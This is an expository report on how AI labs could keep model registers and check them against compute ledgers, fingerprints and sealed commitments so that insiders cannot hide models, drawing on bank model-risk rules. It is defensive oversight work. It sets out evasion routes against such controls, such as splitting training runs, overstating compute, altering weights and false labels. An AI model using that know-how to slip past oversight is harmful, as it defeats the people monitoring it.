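An oversight officer with access to every declared project can't see undeclared ones. A model inventory, or register, can help her find them if she compares it with records that the projects' leaders don't control. Each entry needs enough detail for her to match it to a file, a training run and a person.

### What an entry contains

This is an entry for an invented hacking model, made with the small training run from the earlier example:

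| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | M-0412 |
| Parent model | M-0388, a general model |
| Training dates | 3 March to 1 April |
| Computing used | 694,000 GPU-hours, or 10^24 FLOP |
| Purpose | Finding flaws in software so that defenders can fix them |
| Responsible person | The lead researcher, by name |
| Test results | Broke into 31 of 40 practice networks and refused 2% of harmful requests |
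| Permitted users | Eleven named people, until 30 June |
| Storage place | Two named storage systems |
| Fingerprint | A 64-character code calculated from the weights |

A lab's software can fill in most of a model inventory automatically. The job scheduler records each model's training dates and computing use, the storage system records where the model is kept, and the permission system records who can access it. Someone on the project has to write the model's purpose, and often its test results, so a dishonest project leader could falsify these entries most easily.

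The parent model matters because M-0412 also benefits from its training. If M-0388 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, an entry that listed M-0412's own 10^24 FLOP but not its parent would make a very strong model look like a weak one.

Banks already keep registers like this for their statistical models, such as formulas that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. US regulators described what these registers should contain in 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, publishes a version with a few fields that an AI lab could copy, including any exceptions to policy, the date of the next planned test, and the period for which the bank expects the model to remain valid. An expiry date would be useful at a lab because a model may get more training after its last test, and the old results would then describe an earlier version.

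### Which versions get their own entry

If a lab saves an unfinished model every hour during a 145-day training run, it makes 3,480 checkpoints. Nobody would read a register with a full entry for each one, but if the register omits checkpoints entirely, someone could take one and continue training it privately.

Banks give a variation of a model its own entry in the register if it needs its own validation (an independent check that it works as intended), and they link that entry to the other variations. This rule is sensible for AI models too, because it depends on whether the old test results still apply. Its weakness is that someone must judge whether a new test is needed. The FDIC guidance makes each model's owner responsible for promptly identifying new or changed models, and an owner who is hiding a version won't identify it.

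A lab could reduce the need for judgment by setting thresholds in advance:

| Threshold | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | More than 10^23 FLOP of new training | Short runs that remove a model's safeguards |
| Capability | A hacking score above a set level | Models that nobody has tested |
| Use | Anyone outside the training team can query the model | A model that only its makers use |

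Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and a compute threshold limits the number of entries in the inventory. The lab with 100,000 chips can do about 10^26 FLOP in a month, so a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would produce at most about 1,000 entries a month, and a threshold of 10^24 at most about 100. But if removing a model's safeguards takes 1,000 GPU-hours, it uses 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about one seventieth of the lower threshold, so neither threshold would capture it.

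A capability threshold would catch that model if someone tested it. A use threshold would catch it as soon as the project gave access to an executive outside the team, unless he had himself listed as a team member.

To stop anyone from splitting a run to stay under the computing threshold, the lab can add up all the training a model has had since its parent's last full entry. Five runs of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would then trigger a new full entry. UK bank regulators recommend something similar for models that change a little at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with banks, calls tracking the total effect of small changes a practical way to stop a model from drifting without oversight.

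The best arrangement is probably to use all three thresholds and have software record everything below them. Each saved set of weights would automatically get one line listing its identifier, parent, computing used, owner and fingerprint. A person would have to complete a full entry once the model crossed any threshold. The 3,480 checkpoints would then be 3,480 lines under one entry, and a program could search them so that nobody would have to read them.

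### Matching the register to the compute ledger

A register can look complete and still leave out a model. To test it, an officer can start from the chips and ask what each GPU-hour was for. For one 30-day month, she would:

1. Calculate how many GPU-hours the lab had. With 100,000 chips and 720 hours, the total is 72 million. The number of chips should come from invoices or a physical count, because a project with 1,000 chips that never appear in the compute ledger would not leave a gap in it.
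2. Subtract the jobs that trained or ran a registered model, which used 63.0 million.
3. Subtract idle time and maintenance, which account for 5.5 million. She can check this against power readings.
4. Subtract small experiments that researchers logged but that fell below the thresholds for a full entry. These used 3.1 million.
5. Investigate whatever is left, which is 0.4 million.

At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, each category could contain this much training:

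| Category | GPU-hours | Share of total | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered models | 63.0 million | 87.5% | 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Idle time and maintenance | 5.5 million | 7.6% | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Logged small experiments | 3.1 million | 4.3% | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Unexplained | 0.4 million | 0.6% | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

Even an unexplained share of 0.6% equals 556 chips running nonstop for the whole month. At that rate, someone could complete the small secret run of 10^24 FLOP in under two months. Epoch AI's guess for the further training behind OpenAI's o-series starts at about 10^23 FLOP, so the unexplained computing would be enough for substantial further training of an existing model.

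The officer should check the logged small experiments as well as the gap, because they could contain nearly eight times as much training. Each one may be harmless, but she should add them up by person and by parent model, in case 50 of them are really one project.

She can also run a program that calculates the fingerprint of every set of weights in storage and lists those that aren't in the register. This could find models trained elsewhere or before the lab had a register, which wouldn't appear in this month's GPU-hours.

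### How much of a gap to accept

There will always be some gap, because jobs crash before they write a log, engineers test new chips, and teams lend each other machines without telling anyone. The lab has to decide how much of it can be left unexplained.

A fixed percentage is a poor limit because it allows more hidden training as the lab grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million chips at the end of 2025. At that size, the same 0.6% would be about 10^25 FLOP a month, enough to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A limit set in FLOP would be safer. A limit of 10^23 FLOP a month is about 0.1% of the capacity in the example, and the actual gap is nearly six times that limit. No lab has published its unexplained share, so it is hard to say whether 0.1% is realistic.

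Unexplained hours should also carry over to the next month. Otherwise someone who stayed just below the limit could do 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training in a year, more than the small secret run needs, and every monthly report would look fine.

A tight limit produces many false alarms. Suppose the 0.4 million GPU-hours come from 2,000 jobs that average 200 GPU-hours each. If each job took half an hour to explain, the lab would spend 1,000 hours a month on explanations, plus the time of the researchers who answered the questions. The three officers at the invented company have only 450 working hours a month between them for all their duties.

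Grouping the jobs by person and parent model would make this manageable. If 40 groups accounted for 90% of the hours and each took three hours to check, the work would take 120 hours. The remaining 10% would be about 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the limit, and the officers could check a few of those jobs at random.

An officer who checks 40 groups a month will check 4,800 in ten years, and perhaps one of them will be a hidden project. After the first few hundred innocent explanations, she may get bored and start accepting them too readily. The lab could have someone run an unregistered job now and then to see whether she finds it.

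The lab could also configure the scheduler to reject any job without a register number. This would nearly eliminate the unexplained hours, but researchers in a hurry might enter whichever number was convenient. The lab would then have fewer gaps but more false labels, which are harder to find than gaps.

### Fingerprints and sealed commitments

A program called a hash function calculates the fingerprint from the entire file of weights. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing even one weight produces a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights, so a lab can give it to an auditor without revealing any of the model.

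Besides the regular checks for tampering that Forethought proposes, a lab could set up its computers to load a model only if its fingerprint is in the register. Those computers then couldn't run an unregistered model unless someone who controls the loading software made an exception for it. That is a good reason to require several people to approve changes to that software.

A matching fingerprint is strong evidence that two files are identical, but copies of the same model can have different fingerprints for legitimate reasons, such as when one is encrypted or saved in a different format. An executive could also disguise a copy by altering a single weight, which would change its fingerprint. To find near-copies, the lab would have to compare the weights themselves, which usually remain similar after a short round of further training.

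Fingerprints can also reveal later edits to the register. Suppose the lab doesn't want a regulator to read its entries now, but the regulator wants to be sure that nobody will rewrite them. At the end of each month, the lab can calculate a fingerprint of the whole register and send only that code to the regulator as a sealed commitment. If something goes wrong in September, the regulator can ask for the March register and calculate its fingerprint. If it matches the code the lab sent in March, nobody has changed that version since.

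The procedure needs two refinements. First, the lab should add a long random number to each entry before calculating the code. Without it, someone who knew everything in an entry except a test score from 0 to 100 could try all 101 possibilities until one matched the code. Second, the lab should be able to open one entry without revealing the rest. It can calculate a code for each entry, combine the codes in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one code remains. For a register of 4,096 entries, the lab could then prove that an entry was included by handing over that entry, its random number and 12 other codes.

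A sealed commitment doesn't prove that the register was honest or complete when the lab sealed it. But if someone later discovers a hidden model, the lab can't claim that the model was in the March register. The regulator also needs a legal right to have the commitment opened, because the lab will be least willing to open it when the contents are embarrassing.

### Who sees which fields

A complete register would be useful to a spy, even without any weights or training recipes in it. It would show which model is best at hacking, where the lab keeps it, and which few people can use it, so the spy would know which servers to attack and whom to bribe.

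The lab can reduce this risk by showing each group only the fields it needs:

| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| All staff | How many models exist, how many are for internal use only, and how many GPU-hours are unexplained |
| Staff in a compartment | The entries for their own project's models |
| Board | Each model's purpose, capabilities, responsible person and number of users |
| Oversight officers | Every field |

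All four views should come from the same register, so that anyone who sees two of them can check that their totals agree. An engineer who knows that her team made two versions of a model can check that her project has two entries, even if she knows nothing about the other projects.

Even a simple count can reveal a new model. If a rival hears that the number of internal models with high hacking scores has risen from six to seven, it learns that the lab has finished another one. To reveal less, the lab could publish the counts to staff every quarter and combine small categories.

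Officers need every field, but not for every model at once. The lab could keep the storage places and user names in a separate database that shows one entry at a time, and send an alert if an account opens more than, say, 20 in a day. A thief who took over an officer's account could then open only 20 entries in a day without setting off the alert, instead of copying them all at once.

A list of the people permitted to use a model doesn't record how they use it. Forethought wants labs to tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI systems, for what, and with how much computing, and to publish redacted versions of this information. It also wants independent auditors to have enough access to judge whether the redactions are justified. A register could help by listing the GPU-hours each person has used to run each model. If eleven people are allowed to use a hacking model and one of them accounts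 for 90% of the hours, an officer would want to ask that person about it.

### How complete banks' inventories were

SR 11-7 asked banks to record models in use, in development and recently retired. Each line of business could keep its own list, but one party had to maintain a list for the whole firm, and internal auditors were supposed to check that it was accurate and complete.

In August 2013, the Federal Reserve's *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* reported that some of the largest US banks still couldn't identify all the models they used to work out how much capital they would need in a crisis. These banks also hadn't formally reviewed some models that had a large effect on the results. Banks with stronger practices kept an up-to-date inventory, so the task was possible. The Federal Reserve didn't say how many banks were in each group.

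The UK introduced similar rules later. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, calls for "complete and accurate" information on all models in use, in development or decommissioned. By October 2025 the regulator was telling banks that missing and inaccurate entries had left them with an incomplete view of their overall risk. It didn't say how common the problem was either.

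US government agencies did worse at listing their uses of AI. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories for 2022 and found that only five gave comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had some incomplete or inaccurate data.

Most of these failures were probably due to carelessness, but they still make it easier to hide a model deliberately. If a lab has forgotten to register 100 models, an officer who finds an unregistered one has little reason to suspect a secret project.

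Training a strong AI model takes chips, so a lab can compare its register of models with an independent count of chip use. A bank can't do this, because a banker can build a model in a spreadsheet without leaving a record like this. None of the bank or agency inventories had such a check, so their record is a better guide to registers that rely on people remembering to fill them in than to one checked against chip use.

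US regulators have since relaxed their approach. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which describes keeping an inventory as "common industry practice". The guidance no longer mentions recently retired models or tells internal auditors to check whether the inventory is complete. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

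The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because both are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about these systems. For now, the best-known precedent for a model register doesn't apply to the models a frontier lab would need to register.

### What labs have to record today

None of the four laws on reporting internal models clearly requires a lab to keep a complete register of its models. The three state laws require summaries of risk assessments, and the EU's list of models with systemic risk leaves out smaller models.

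The EU's code of practice comes closest to a complete inventory of a lab's models. Companies that sign it agree to keep up-to-date documentation for every general-purpose model they distribute in the EU, except free, open-source models without systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for a unique identifier and for evidence that the model is authentic, such as a secure hash. A copy from the compliance software company Dastra also includes a field for models that result from modifying another model. The form has tick boxes for which of three groups of readers get each piece of information, and one group gets the model's name but not the evidence of authenticity.

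These are several of the fields a complete inventory needs, but the form is for released models. It includes a release date and the names of publicly available versions, which a model kept internal does not have.

OpenAI's rules have a similar gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has released, and some internal models if the risk comes from getting around oversight mechanisms. A hacking model that obeyed an executive might not be covered. Nobody could therefore learn from the framework how many internal models OpenAI has.

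OpenAI may have had to list its jobs more thoroughly since the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026 it said that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the highest-risk work and hadn't covered every training run or model use that involved tools. It has since expanded the monitoring. To be sure that the new system misses nothing, OpenAI would need a nearly complete list of those jobs. If it has one, it has already done much of the work of building a register.

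### False entries that pass the count

The matching procedure checks that every GPU-hour has a label, but not that the label is true. An executive could have a model trained to break into rivals' computers and register it as a tool for defenders. If the dates, amount of computing, storage location and fingerprint are all recorded correctly, the unexplained hours won't rise and the file count will still match.

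Labels in an inventory can be wrong without anyone lying. The Prudential Regulation Authority found banks whose policies rated every AI model as at least medium complexity but whose inventories listed some as low. A program could have caught those entries by comparing them with the policy, but it couldn't catch a false purpose that way because the policy doesn't contain each model's actual purpose.

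Someone could also hide a second model in a legitimate model's entry by overstating the computing that model used. If the project leaders overstated the 63.0 million registered GPU-hours by 1%, they would free up 630,000, more than the unexplained gap. Engineers can estimate the computing a run needs from the size of the model and the amount of data, but not to within 1%. A run that gets 25% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed takes 4% more GPU-hours than one that gets 26%. Comparing the leaders' figures with the scheduler's log would expose a simple overstatement, but not a second model trained under the first one's register number. The file count might reveal the second model if its weights were still on the lab's storage.

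To catch false entries, the officers have to examine some of the models. If they retest a random 10% every month and can recognize a false entry when they test it, a false entry would have a 28% chance of going undetected for a year (0.9^12). Testing 20% a month would cut that to about 7%.

The officers would need to test for things the entry doesn't mention. If they tested a supposedly defensive tool only on defence, they could confirm its label without learning whether it can also attack. Even thorough tests might miss a secret loyalty in a model whose entry is accurate in every field. The officers could at least use the register to find the model, and its training data too if the lab added a field for it.
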